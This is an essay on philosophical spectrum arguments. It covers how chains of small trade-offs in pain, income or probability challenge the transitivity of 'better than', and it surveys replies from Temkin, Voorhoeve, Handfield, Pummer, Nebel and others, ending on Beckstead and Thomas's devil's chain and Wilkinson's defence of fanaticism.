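# Spectrum arguments: chains of small trade-offs, the transitivity of "better than", and fanaticism about tiny probabilities

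## How can a chain of small trade-offs threaten the transitivity of "better than"?

A spectrum argument, or continuum argument, connects two very different options by a finite series of small trade-offs. Each step makes things slightly worse in one respect and much better in another, so it looks like an improvement. Yet the last option looks clearly worse than the first. The series can also run in reverse, so that each step looks like a change for the worse but the last option looks better than the first. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used such chains to challenge the transitivity of "better than", a principle that most ethicists and economists take for granted. Other philosophers have since built chains in which each step slightly lowers the probability of a payoff but makes the payoff much larger.

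Transitivity is the principle that when one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. The dispute is about "all things considered better than", which compares two options after giving every relevant factor its due weight. For example, if one job pays more but has worse hours than another, deciding which is better all things considered means weighing pay, hours and everything else that matters. Some philosophers think transitivity follows from the meaning of these words alone. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, lets them use the words that way but uses them in a different sense, which he calls "reason-involving": A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, given all the factors that matter for comparing those two. He argues that whether this relation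 is transitive depends on the structure of value, so a definition cannot settle it.

People rely on transitivity more often than they notice. Someone choosing among seven cars can compare two, drop the worse one, compare the better one with a third, and so on, finding the best car in six comparisons. But suppose car A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Then the buyer has no more reason to drop B for being worse than A than to drop A for being worse than C, and the final choice depends on the order of the comparisons.

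The principle is also an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. A prospect (often called a "lottery") is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A prospect with a 20% chance of 100 units of value and an 80% chance of 10 units has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value will therefore rank it above a sure 25 units and below a sure 30. Such a ranking must be transitive, because it orders prospects by a single number.

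### Rachels' pain series

Temkin credits Rachels with the first spectrum argument against transitivity, in work from 1993. Temkin published a version in 1996, crediting Rachels with the original example, and Rachels (1998) then made the case himself. Carlson notes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that Roy Harrod had described a roughly similar case in 1936, but Harrod did not conclude that "better than" is not transitive.

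Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out a version of Rachels' series. State A is one year of excruciating agony. State B is two years of slightly less intense pain. Each later state, through the alphabet, again doubles the duration and slightly reduces the intensity. State Z is 2^25 (about 34 million) years of pain no worse than a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. The lives that contain these pains are equally long and otherwise alike; the rest of each life might be spent unconscious.

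Of any two neighbouring cases, the later one looks worse, because it doubles the time in pain for only a slight drop in intensity. A crude measure of badness is intensity multiplied by years. If the agony in A has an intensity of 100 and each step reduces the intensity by a sixth, A comes to 100, B to about 167 and C to about 278. The total keeps rising, reaching about 35 million at Z, where the intensity has fallen to about 1.

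Most people would rather have Z, the hangnail for however many years, than A, the year of torture, so Z seems better than A. But A is better than B and B is better than C, so by transitivity A is better than C. C is better than D, so A is also better than D, and after twenty-four such inferences A is better than Z. This contradicts the judgment that Z is better than A, since no option is both better and worse than another. Nebel calls someone who accepts all twenty-six comparisons, and with them a circle of betterness, a "cyclist". Rachels needs less than a circle, because transitivity fails even if every step is for the worse and Z is merely *not worse* than A.

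The doubling is a simplification. *Hedonic Value*, Rachels's 1998 dissertation, multiplies the duration by a hundred at each step, so that B lasts a century and Z lasts 10^50 years. The larger factor matters at the mild end of the series. If intensity fell by equal amounts instead of equal proportions, from 101 to 97 to 93 and eventually to 9, 5 and 1, the last step would remove four fifths of the pain's intensity and only double its length. It is far from clear that this would be a change for the worse. With a hundredfold increase in length, the added duration would far outweigh the drop in intensity.

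One may also suspect that nobody can grasp 10^50 years, and that Z is actually much worse than A. Rachels gives an argument for this suspicion before answering it. Suppose that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony. Suppose too that a period of pain is exactly as bad as its parts added together, so long as each part lasts at least three seconds. A year contains about ten million three-second stretches (Rachels writes ten billion, a slip that does not affect the reasoning). Since each stretch of agony is less bad than a million years of mild pain, the year of agony is less bad than some ten trillion years of mild pain. Z lasts vastly longer than that, so it is worse still.

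Anyone who prefers Z must therefore give up one of the two suppositions. Rachels keeps the one about adding up, because he thinks that how a period of pain feels consists in how its parts feel. He rejects the claim about three seconds, on which neither he nor many of the people he knew had a firm opinion. The reasoning is valid, but it commits him to the view that three seconds of the worst agony are at least as bad as a million years of mild pain. His grounds for this view include a confident judgement about a period far longer than the age of the universe.

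His other example avoids such durations by using nine headaches, from five minutes of excruciating migraine to a full day of a headache slightly worse than unconsciousness. Each is about twice as long as the one before and somewhat milder. Rachels stipulates that the sufferer of a shorter headache spends the rest of the day unconscious, or no better off than that, so that nobody picks the migraine just to get back to normal life. He also sets aside the dread of pain to come. Most of the migraine sufferers he talked to preferred the mild headache for a day. Because the series is short, its steps are not so small. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, so by the crude measure of intensity times length, every step can be for the worse only if the migraine is less than 288 times as intense as the last headache. Rachels thinks eight reductions are more than enough to get from the migraine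 to the mild headache. A reader who thinks the two are further apart than that will want more steps, and therefore a longer last headache.

According to Rachels, intensity counts differently for pains far apart in the series because pains that differ enormously in intensity differ in kind. Neighbouring pains differ only in degree, and extra time can outweigh that difference, but no extra time can outweigh the difference between pains at opposite ends of the series.

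### Torture, mosquito bites and the two Standard Views

Temkin reaches the same clash by asking his audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better, for you or someone you love, to have a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. In the second, they compare two lives, both perhaps very long. One life has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill removes all memory of the pain and no lasting harm remains. The other has sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture.

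At a lecture in 2012, everyone in an audience of about forty preferred the shorter, slightly sharper pain, and all but one preferred the life with sixteen bites. Temkin says he has asked thousands of people over the years, and he estimates that well over 95% answer each question in these ways. His estimate is an impression from lecturing, not the result of a controlled study. The question about neighbouring pains also doesn't specify any intensities or durations. Temkin considers this a strength, because people seem to be agreeing to a general truth. But they may equally be picturing a moderate pain that lasts an hour or a week, and never considering a faint itch that lasts ten thousand or fifty thousand years. The answers do show that people readily make both judgements, which is enough to raise a puzzle about common beliefs.

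Together, these answers produce a chain of lives, each of which includes fifteen mosquito bites a month. The first life adds two years of torture, the next adds a slightly milder pain for several times as long, and so on until the last, which adds a pain equal to one more bite a month for most of a very long life. The answer about neighbouring pains implies that each life is better than the next, but the answer about mosquito bites implies that the last is much better than the first.

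Temkin traces the two answers to two general principles. According to the First Standard View, trade-offs between quality and number are sometimes desirable: a more intense pain is better than a milder, longer one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration large enough. According to the Second Standard View, such trade-offs are sometimes undesirable however large the numbers: a pain that would blight a life is worse than one that would hardly affect it, however long the milder pain lasts. The two views are compatible, since the first covers pains close together in intensity and the second covers pains far apart. They conflict only when transitivity is applied to a chain of pains in which each is close in intensity to the next but the first and last are far apart.

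A chain of trade-offs threatens transitivity only if it reaches the mild end in a finite number of steps. If the drops in intensity that extra time can outweigh kept getting smaller, the chain might never get there. Carlson therefore assumes that there is a fixed small drop that a long enough extension outweighs anywhere on the scale. He finds this just as plausible as the looser assumption, which lets the size of the drop vary. He adds that human beings can hardly distinguish infinitely many levels of pain anyway.

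The argument does not depend on very long lives. In a review of *Rethinking the Good*, the 2012 book behind Temkin's article, Kraut retells a version with many people who all live at the same time. Ten people are severely depressed six days a week. It would be worse for fifty people (or a thousand, if fifty seems too few) to have a slightly milder depression five days a week. If the series continues in this way, it ends with an enormous population who each feel "pretty down" once a month, which seems much better than ten people in torment.

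### Where the standards of comparison might shift

If both Standard Views are true and transitivity is false, value must have a structure that permits this. Temkin describes two possible structures. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We can assess an outcome by itself, weighing the happiness, equality, freedom and whatever else it contains, and arrive at a degree of goodness that a number can represent. Transitivity follows because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, and comparing the outcomes doesn't change their numbers.

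On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's value, or their weight, can depend on what the outcome is compared with. Temkin thinks most people judge the pain series this way. When they compare neighbouring pains, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare the two ends of the series, they instead ask which pain would wreck a life. A can then be better than B, and B better than C, on all the factors relevant to each comparison. But different factors can decide between A and C, so A might not be better than C.

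Weights that can shift from one comparison to the next may still produce a transitive ranking, and Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the comparative view gives intransitivity only very limited support. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, points out that fixed internal values secure transitivity only if they can be ranked along a single line. For example, every population in a series could have two permanent scores, one for average well-being and one for total well-being, with the total deciding when two averages are close and the average deciding when they are very far apart. If each population is much larger than the one before and slightly worse off on average, then each is better than the one before, but in a long enough series the first is better than the last, even though no score ever changes. Temkin's contrast therefore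 holds for the version of the Internal Aspects View that he spells out, with one number per outcome. The shifting standards he finds in people's judgements are one explanation of such a cycle, and a rule for combining several fixed scores is a rival explanation.

For many years Temkin concluded from arguments like these that "all things considered better than" is not transitive. He now thinks that claim is too strong. He says his arguments are impossibility arguments, which prove that certain premises cannot all be true but leave open which of them is false. In the pain series the premises are transitivity and the two Standard Views, and he finds each of them very hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls in the air, who lets one fall, then cannot bear to see it hit the ground and saves it by letting go of another. Someone who is surer of transitivity than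 of the judgement about mosquito bites can therefore accept every step of Temkin's reasoning and conclude that this judgement is wrong.

### A dollar at a time

In a paper of 2001 Temkin carried the method over to risk. His chain is a series of yearly incomes that begins above $1 million and falls by one dollar at each step until it reaches nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, examine his claim that four principles about this chain are inconsistent:

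- Continuity for easy cases: of any three neighbouring incomes, the middle one is exactly as good as some prospect that gives either the higher or the lower. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for the risk of losing one.
- Transitivity, applied to prospects as well as to sure outcomes.
- Substitution of equivalents: replacing one prize in a prospect by an equally good prize, or by an equally good prospect, leaves the value of the whole unchanged.
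- Discontinuity for the extreme case: for someone with a very good income, no chance of one more dollar, however large, is worth any risk, however small, of losing everything.

Temkin tried to show that the first three principles together rule out the last. His proof assigned a number to every outcome and valued each prospect at its expected value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this worse than question-begging. Any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 = 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2. So once outcomes have numbers and prospects have expected values, there must be some probability at which a gamble between $1,000,001 and nothing is as good as a sure $1,000,000. If every dollar adds the same value, that probability is 1,000,000 in 1,000,001. The proof's opening assumptions therefore already imply the result that Temkin meant to derive through a long chain, so the proof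 doesn't need the chain.

They then supply a proof that makes no such assumption. Take five outcomes, *a* to *e*, each better than the next. By continuity for easy cases there are probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, all above zero and below one, such that

- *b* is as good as a chance *p* of *a*, and otherwise *c*;
- *c* is as good as a chance *q* of *b*, and otherwise *d*;
- *d* is as good as a chance *r* of *c*, and otherwise *e*.

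By substitution, we can replace *d* in the second line with the prospect that is as good as *d*. By transitivity, *c* is then as good as a prospect that may end in *e*. If we then replace *c* in the first line with that prospect, *b* is as good as a prospect that ends in *e* with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), which is greater than zero. For example, if *p*, *q* and *r* are all 1/2, *b* is as good as a 1/2 chance of *a*, a 1/4 chance of *b*, a 1/8 chance of *c* and a 1/8 chance of *e*. The same method works for a chain of any length. On the income chain, it implies that the second-best income is exactly as good as a gamble whose best outcome is one more dollar and which might bring ruin.

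This is not quite what Temkin set out to prove, because the gamble has intermediate prizes as well as the best and the worst. But it still conflicts with the thought behind the extreme case, that such a gain is not worth any risk of ruin. One might object that the risk is now tiny, roughly one in 2^1,000,000 at even odds over a million steps, and that people cross busy streets to pick up a bargain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the question is whether someone who refuses such a risk must be unreasonable, and that other people's willingness to take it does not show this.

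Temkin's paper gave readers the impression that transitivity should be given up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard that as a desperate measure and examine the other premises first. Substitution is more doubtful than Temkin allowed. A cautious person might value a sure $1,000 as highly as a 90% chance of $3,000. If there is only a 50% chance of receiving whichever option they choose, the same person may prefer the gamble, since the $1,000 is no longer certain and the added risk is slight. But even without substitution, the conflict returns if continuity covers prospects as well as sure incomes, and if anything exactly as good as a slightly worse thing is itself slightly worse. A gamble that is exactly as good as the third income, and that carries some risk of ruin, then counts as only slightly worse than the second income, so continuity applies to it directly.

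Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find the fault in the remaining principle, continuity for easy cases. Somewhere between a million dollars and nothing, the chain passes from satisfactory incomes to unsatisfactory ones. Someone guaranteed the lowest satisfactory income might reasonably decline any gamble that risks an unsatisfactory income for the sake of one more dollar, whatever the odds, and continuity fails at that point. The principle looks plausible only because the border is vague, so no particular three incomes provide a definite counterexample. The ancient puzzle of the heap has the same form. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something less, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that Temkin's result gives no reason to reject transitivity.

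Their diagnosis implies that a single dollar can matter a great deal. They concede that it can seem irrational to care so much about the word "satisfactory" when the incomes on either side of the border hardly differ, but reply that people do care about leading at least a satisfactory life. The diagnosis also does not automatically carry over to Rachels' pains. When his argument was called another puzzle about heaps, Rachels replied that removing one grain from a heap seems to make no difference, whereas each step in the series of pains makes a large one.

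Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the same conflict without the substitution principle. It assumes instead that better odds can always make up for a slight worsening of a gamble's bad outcome, which is hard to deny for someone who, when no risk is involved, simply wants as much income as possible. Stefánsson avoids the conflict by exempting catastrophic outcomes from this assumption and from continuity between neighbours. The remaining principles are consistent with transitivity and with refusing to risk a very good income for one more dollar. On Temkin's chain, the exemption sets a threshold at some number of dollars, perhaps a vague one. Better odds can always compensate for losing a dollar above the threshold, but they need not compensate for losing the dollar that crosses it.

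## Can transitivity be kept, and at what cost?

Anyone who keeps transitivity has to explain away either the judgement that a year of torture is worse than any amount of mild pain or the judgement that every step in the pain series towards mild pain makes things worse. Some philosophers think we have to keep transitivity because the meaning of "better" guarantees it.

### Is transitivity true by definition?

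The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, like other comparatives. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, it follows that Ann is taller than Cal, without any need to measure them against each other. Temkin reports that Thomas Nagel, Tim Scanlon and Derek Parfit once held a similar view. He responds by using "better than" only in its "reason-involving" sense, because a definition can't settle whether that sense is transitive.

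Nebel objects that the spectrum arguments are stated in terms of "better than", and that we should not be convinced by premises whose meaning nobody has explained. This is a fair demand, although Temkin partly meets it by saying which relation he has in mind. But even if "better" is transitive by definition, the definition doesn't tell us which judgement about pain is mistaken, or whether to choose the torture or the hangnail.

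Another way to save transitivity is to describe the options more finely. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of Temkin's book, applies this method to a choice between curing one young person of a fatal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Suppose you should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. These judgments seem circular. Voorhoeve describes a principle that would justify all three, on which a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The billions' claims are then strong enough to count when compared with those of the 10,000, but not when compared with the claim of someone who is dying.

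On this principle, "helping the billions when their claims count" and "helping the billions when their claims don't count" are different outcomes. The first is better than helping the 10,000, which is better than saving the one, which is better than the second, so the ranking isn't circular.

Temkin objects that this makes transitivity much less useful, since we can no longer compare two options without knowing what else is available. Voorhoeve replies that the main point of transitivity is to avoid cases where every option is worse than some other option. This is not such a case, because if all three options are available, you should help the 10,000.

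Still, redescription could remove any circle, so it needs a good reason for drawing the distinction. In Voorhoeve's case the reason is respect for a person who has far more at stake than anyone else. In Rachels' series all the pains belong to one life, so there are no competing claims. Voorhoeve answers that case by questioning the judgements themselves.

### Is enough mild pain worse than torture?

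Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, without upper limit. A totalist can accept every step in the pain series and the conclusion that the 34 million years of hangnail pain are far worse than the year of agony.

Temkin calls the totalist position "admirably consistent" but thinks few people can accept its implications. On this view, if enough people each got one lick of a lollipop, that would make up for an innocent person's years of unbearable agony and slow, lonely death. A long enough existence like an oyster's would also be better for the one living it than a million years of flourishing human life.

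Totalists reply that our reactions to such cases are unreliable because the numbers are so large. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, lists Broome, Alastair Norcross and Michael Huemer among the philosophers who distrust these intuitions. According to Huemer, we tend to judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel when we think about it, and we can only feel so much. A billion years of pain might be a thousand times as bad as a million years, but nobody feels a thousand times the aversion. Huemer thinks Temkin relies too much on reactions like these and too little on abstract principles such as transitivity, which people with very different moral views find obvious.

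This explanation works best for series that run to millions of years. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, avoids such durations with a list of twelve experiences that starts with a month of excruciating torture, passes through food poisoning, flu and migraine, and ends with many years of a mosquito bite. Handfield doubts that we can weigh millions of years of mild discomfort, but is confident that many years of the bite are better than a month of the torture. Distrust of large numbers gives no reason to doubt that judgement.

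Voorhoeve has another explanation, which casts doubt on short series too. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* (2007) first set it out, and the review of Temkin's book develops it. It draws on two groups of psychological studies. In the first, when people chose between options that were similar in one respect and different in another, they concentrated on the difference and gave the similar respect too little weight. Neighbouring pains in the series are similar in intensity but very different in length, so people will probably give too little weight to the drop in intensity.

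The other studies found that people judge painful episodes mainly by their intensity and give surprisingly little weight to their length, unless something draws attention to it. Someone comparing the torture with the mosquito bite will notice both differences, but the difference in intensity is so striking that length will probably count for less than it did when they compared neighbouring episodes in the sequence.

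The first error would make the steps look worse than they are, so someone who rejects a step can appeal to it. The second would make the mild end look better than it is, so a totalist can appeal to that one. Voorhoeve claims only that at least one of the judgements, about a step or about the two ends, is suspect. The evidence comes from other kinds of choices, so it can't show where in the series people go wrong. But it makes the whole set of judgements a poor basis for rejecting transitivity.

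It is also unclear how many people outside Temkin's audiences make all these judgements. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knows of, which concerned trade-offs between different people, found that only a minority of respondents accepted both views that create the conflict.

Temkin replies that the judgment at each step is too obvious to be the product of a bias. On a scale where extreme pain is −597 and very mild pain is just below zero, he doubts that Voorhoeve would choose four years at −596 over two years at −597. Voorhoeve answers that if each step lowered the pain by one unit and doubled its length, the mild pain at the end would last longer than the age of the universe. A series that fits into anything like a human life needs far fewer steps and much larger drops in intensity, which makes it less obvious that the longer pain is always worse.

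Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough. A man of 5'2" is very short and a man of 6'4" is very tall, yet seven increases of two inches lead from one to the other. If pain were similar, seven doublings would lead from one year of torture to 128 years of a mosquito bite. Voorhoeve points out that Temkin gives no reason to think that pain is similar. As with Rachels' headaches, if pain is measured crudely as intensity times length, all seven steps can be for the worse only if the torture is less than 128 times as intense as the bite.

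### Does one of the steps fail?

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, argue that the steps might never reach the mild pain. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems unable to overtake a tortoise because he must first cover endlessly many ever shorter distances. Carlson explains how the same thing could happen with pain. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1. The intensities in the series might then be 51, 34.3, 26, 21 and so on (1 + 100/2, 1 + 100/3, 1 + 100/4, 1 + 100/5, ...), always falling but never reaching 1. Every pain in this series could be worse than the one before, and the hangnail could still be better than all of them, without violating transitivity.

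This objection fails if, as Carlson assumes, there is a fixed drop in pain intensity that extra time can always outweigh. It also fails if people can distinguish only a limited number of levels of pain. Both assumptions are plausible, so anyone who wants to reject a step needs a better reason.

Pummer asks what rejecting a step would involve. It would mean that, at some point in the series, a barely perceptible drop in intensity makes up for any increase in length. One way this could happen is if extra time eventually stopped making a pain much worse. Pummer tests this idea with an example from Caspar Hare. A coin toss decides whether you die immediately or first endure a very long pain. You are offered a candy bar before the immediate death, on condition that the pain, if you get it, will last a million times longer. If extra time hardly matters once a pain is long enough, you should accept.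 The alternative is that extra time keeps making the pain worse but the slight drop in intensity outweighs it anyway, however long the pain lasts. This gives a tiny difference unlimited weight. (Timidity, the view that a slight fall in probability sometimes cannot be made up for by any payoff, breaks a chain of probabilities in a similar way.)

Pummer calls this kind of imbalance "hypersensitivity" and argues that giving up transitivity doesn't get rid of it. The argument compares every pain with the same two years of torture:

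- Three years of torture are worse than two years of torture.
- If some length of one pain is worse than two years of torture, then some much greater length of a slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture.
- So, after enough steps, some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

This argument doesn't use transitivity. To avoid its conclusion, Temkin would have to say that somewhere in the series, one pain is worse than two years of torture if it lasts long enough, but a slightly milder pain is not, however long it lasts. That would mean that no extra duration can make up for a slight drop in intensity. If Temkin can accept this in comparisons with the torture, it is hard to see why he should find it so implausible in comparisons between neighbouring pains.

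Pummer argues that the second premise can appeal even to people who don't already believe in transitivity. It covers only a special case, in which one pain is slightly milder and much longer than another, and its appeal comes from the idea of treating like cases alike. Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View can still say that different factors matter when the comparison is with torture. Pummer answers that Temkin finds both that view and transitivity plausible, and that someone could likewise find both the view and the second premise plausible. This shows that the premise keeps some force, but not that it is true. Pummer concludes that the pain series gives only a weak reason to reject transitivity, and does not say which of the other claims is false.

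Handfield does reject some of the steps, but without saying that they are for the better. Some neighbouring experiences may be unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Handfield imagines someone working through the twelve experiences who usually prefers the shorter, sharper of two neighbours, but prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. At two points, one of them between flu and migraine, this person will not swap either experience for the other. Adding a small bonus to one of them doesn't change this, which suggests that the two are not equally good, since a bonus would make one of two equally good experiences better.

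The chain must contain at least two such gaps. If the flu and the migraine were the only unranked neighbours, the migraine would be better than the bite, the bite better than the torture, and the torture better than the flu. By transitivity the migraine would be better than the flu, so the two would be ranked.

Two gaps solve this problem, but the same reasoning implies that the mosquito bite cannot be better than any experience between them. If the second gap falls among the forms of torture, then many years of a mosquito bite are not better than a much shorter period of mild torture. The implication is easier to accept if the gaps fall on either side of the migraine. The bite is then better than the flu and everything before it, though still not better than years of migraine.

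Handfield admits that nobody can say with confidence where the gaps in the ranking are. If the steps are small enough, each will look like a clear change for the worse. But Temkin cannot say where transitivity fails either, and Handfield thinks unranked neighbours are easier to reconcile with our picture of rational choice than cycles are.

### What would giving up transitivity cost?

The best-known objection to giving up transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A might pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. Rachels and Temkin reply that a rational person would foresee this and refuse to trade.

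Handfield answers that the problem doesn't depend on repeated trades. Suppose someone may choose any of the twelve experiences, once and for free. If the ranking of the experiences forms a circle, each is worse than some other, so the person has no more reason to avoid the torture than any of the others. A preference for not going broke doesn't help here. Temkin and Rachels would need a rule for choosing that excludes the torture, and Handfield finds none in their replies.

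Huemer raises a problem for circular rankings when pains are combined. Suppose four pains form a circle: B is worse than A, C than B, D than C, and A than D. Replacing A with B and C with D makes both pains worse, so B and D together seem worse than A and C together. But replacing D with A and B with C also makes both pains worse, so A and C together seem worse than B and D together. To avoid ranking each pair as worse than the other, someone who accepts circular rankings would have to deny that replacing every part of a collection with something worse makes the collection worse.

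Problems like these may not show that transitivity is true. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, largely agrees with the philosopher Oscar Horta that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the predicament that spectrum arguments create. But Temkin says he is looking for the truth, which may be that some of our questions don't have the kind of answers we hoped for. This is a reasonable reply to someone who merely points out how useful transitivity is, but it doesn't answer Nebel, who argues that the judgements behind the spectrum arguments conflict with other claims that seem just as obvious as transitivity.

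Nebel's argument uses a series of lives that contain both pleasure and pain. The first life has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. Each life therefore seems worse than the one before. The last life has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of very mild pain. Someone who thinks no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure is as good as ecstasy, will nevertheless judge the first life bad and the last good.

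The series conflicts with the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. The first life is bad and the second is worse, so the second is bad. The third is worse than the second, so it is bad too, and so on to the last life, which was supposed to be good. Similarly, if anything better than something good is also good, then the first life must be good, because the last one is. To avoid these results, one must say that somewhere in the series a good life is worse than a life that isn't good. The argument neither uses transitivity nor compares the first life directly with the last, so it also applies to people who reject transitivity without accepting that "better than" can go in circles.

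One reason to accept the two principles is that adjectives generally follow the same pattern: if Ann is tall and Beth is taller, then Beth is tall. Temkin suggests that "hairy" may be an exception. Suppose we start with an evenly covered head and repeatedly add many hairs while making their distribution slightly less even. Each head might count as hairier than the one before, yet the last could have a bald spot six inches wide and so not be hairy. Nebel finds it incredible that a bald spot could stop a head from being hairy, however much hair it has, without also stopping it from being hairier than a hairy head.

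Nebel also appeals to what we have reason to want. If one life is good, we have reason to want it, and if another is better, we have more reason to want that one. It would be very strange to want the first and prefer the second to it, yet not want the second. Nebel thinks these considerations together count heavily against rejecting the principles, but doesn't claim they are a decisive proof.

The remaining way to avoid the problem is to say that nothing is good or bad, only better or worse than something else. A life might count as good by one standard and bad by another, just as a basketball player can be tall for a child and short for a professional. But Nebel points out that the problem returns as soon as we fix one standard. For example, when deciding whether to create someone, we might call a life good if it is better than no life at all. By that standard, the first life still seems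 bad and the last still seems good, yet each step from first to last still seems to be for the worse.

Nebel therefore concludes that we should reject the spectrum arguments, but is less sure which judgement in them is wrong. The proposal that some neighbours in the series are unranked seems unpromising. If two things can be compared at all, and one is bad while the other isn't, then the bad one is surely worse. So if the first life is bad, and the second is either worse or unranked but comparable, then the second must be bad too. Repeating this step again leads to the conclusion that the last life is bad. Handfield could reply that some neighbours can't be compared at all. Nebel finds this hard to believe of such similar lives, since the usual examples of things that can't be compared are very different, like Shakespeare and the square root of two.

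Nebel tentatively suggests that the steps exploit the vagueness of "bad" and "worse", much as the puzzle of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". Health is similarly vague. A slightly higher blood sugar level doesn't seem enough to make a healthy person unhealthy if their blood pressure improves greatly at the same time. But if their blood sugar keeps rising, they will eventually be unhealthy, even if everything else about them is perfect. If this is right, not every step is for the worse, although we may never be able to identify one that isn't. Nebel remains open to the totalist answer, that enough mild discomfort would be worse than any period of agony, but finds it hard to accept.

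## How does a chain of small risks lead to fanaticism?

Several replies to Rachels' series depend on facts about pain, such as how finely people can distinguish its levels. A chain of probabilities is harder to answer this way, because probability has a precise scale with no natural border between "high" and "low". *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) builds such a chain from a bargain with the devil.

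A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and nothing otherwise. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of happy years grows by a factor of 9.99.

| Trades made | Happy years on offer | Chance of getting them |
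|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 1 in 2 |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | just under 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the ticket's chance of paying off by 0.999, so the chance falls below one in a million at the 13,809th trade (ln(10^6) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 13,808.6). After an hour and 50,000 trades with the devil, the ticket is almost worthless, and its holder dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. The payoff grows along this chain as the probability shrinks, whereas in Temkin's chain of incomes the payoff shrank by a dollar at a time.

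Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must accept at least one of these claims:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite payoff such that this chance of getting it is better than getting the first payoff for sure.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there are cases where no increase in the payoff makes up for one.
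- Non-transitivity: "better than" is not transitive for prospects.

If timidity is false, then on some definition of "slight", a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. We can start with a sure payoff, lower its probability slightly, raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better, and repeat. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so recklessness follows. The probabilities can't get stuck above 1/2, for example, because as they approached it they would eventually come so close that one slight fall would reach 1/2 and another would go below it.

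Totalists who rank prospects by expected value are already committed to recklessness, because a large enough number of lives multiplied by any nonzero probability exceeds any fixed number. The devil's chain also leads to recklessness, but without assuming that prospects should be ranked by expected value.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the reckless conclusion. Fanaticism here is the claim that for any finite value *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, there is a finite value *V* such that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise 0, is better than *v* for sure. The 0 is only a baseline and can represent a world that already contains many happy lives.

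The paper's opening example is a donor with $2,000 who is choosing between two charities. One would be certain to prevent one death from malaria with the money. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If fanaticism is true, and a better prize makes a prospect better, then funding the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

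Many people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor guides, and cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. The study shows that people can treat a chance of 1 in 100 as if it were nothing, but it doesn't show how much weight a chance of 1 in 10^100 deserves, so the case for fanaticism has to rest on other arguments.

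Wilkinson's simplest argument is a chain like the devil's. It starts with one life saved for certain. The next prospect is a 0.999999 chance of saving 10^10 lives, and the one after that a 0.999999² chance of saving 10^(10^10). After about 13.8 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Besides transitivity, the argument needs a premise called Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed number *r* below 1 such that, whatever the payoff and its probability, multiplying the probability by *r* can be made up for by a large enough payoff. The less likely, larger payoff is then better. (The published definition has the comparison the other way round, but the argument only works in this direction.)

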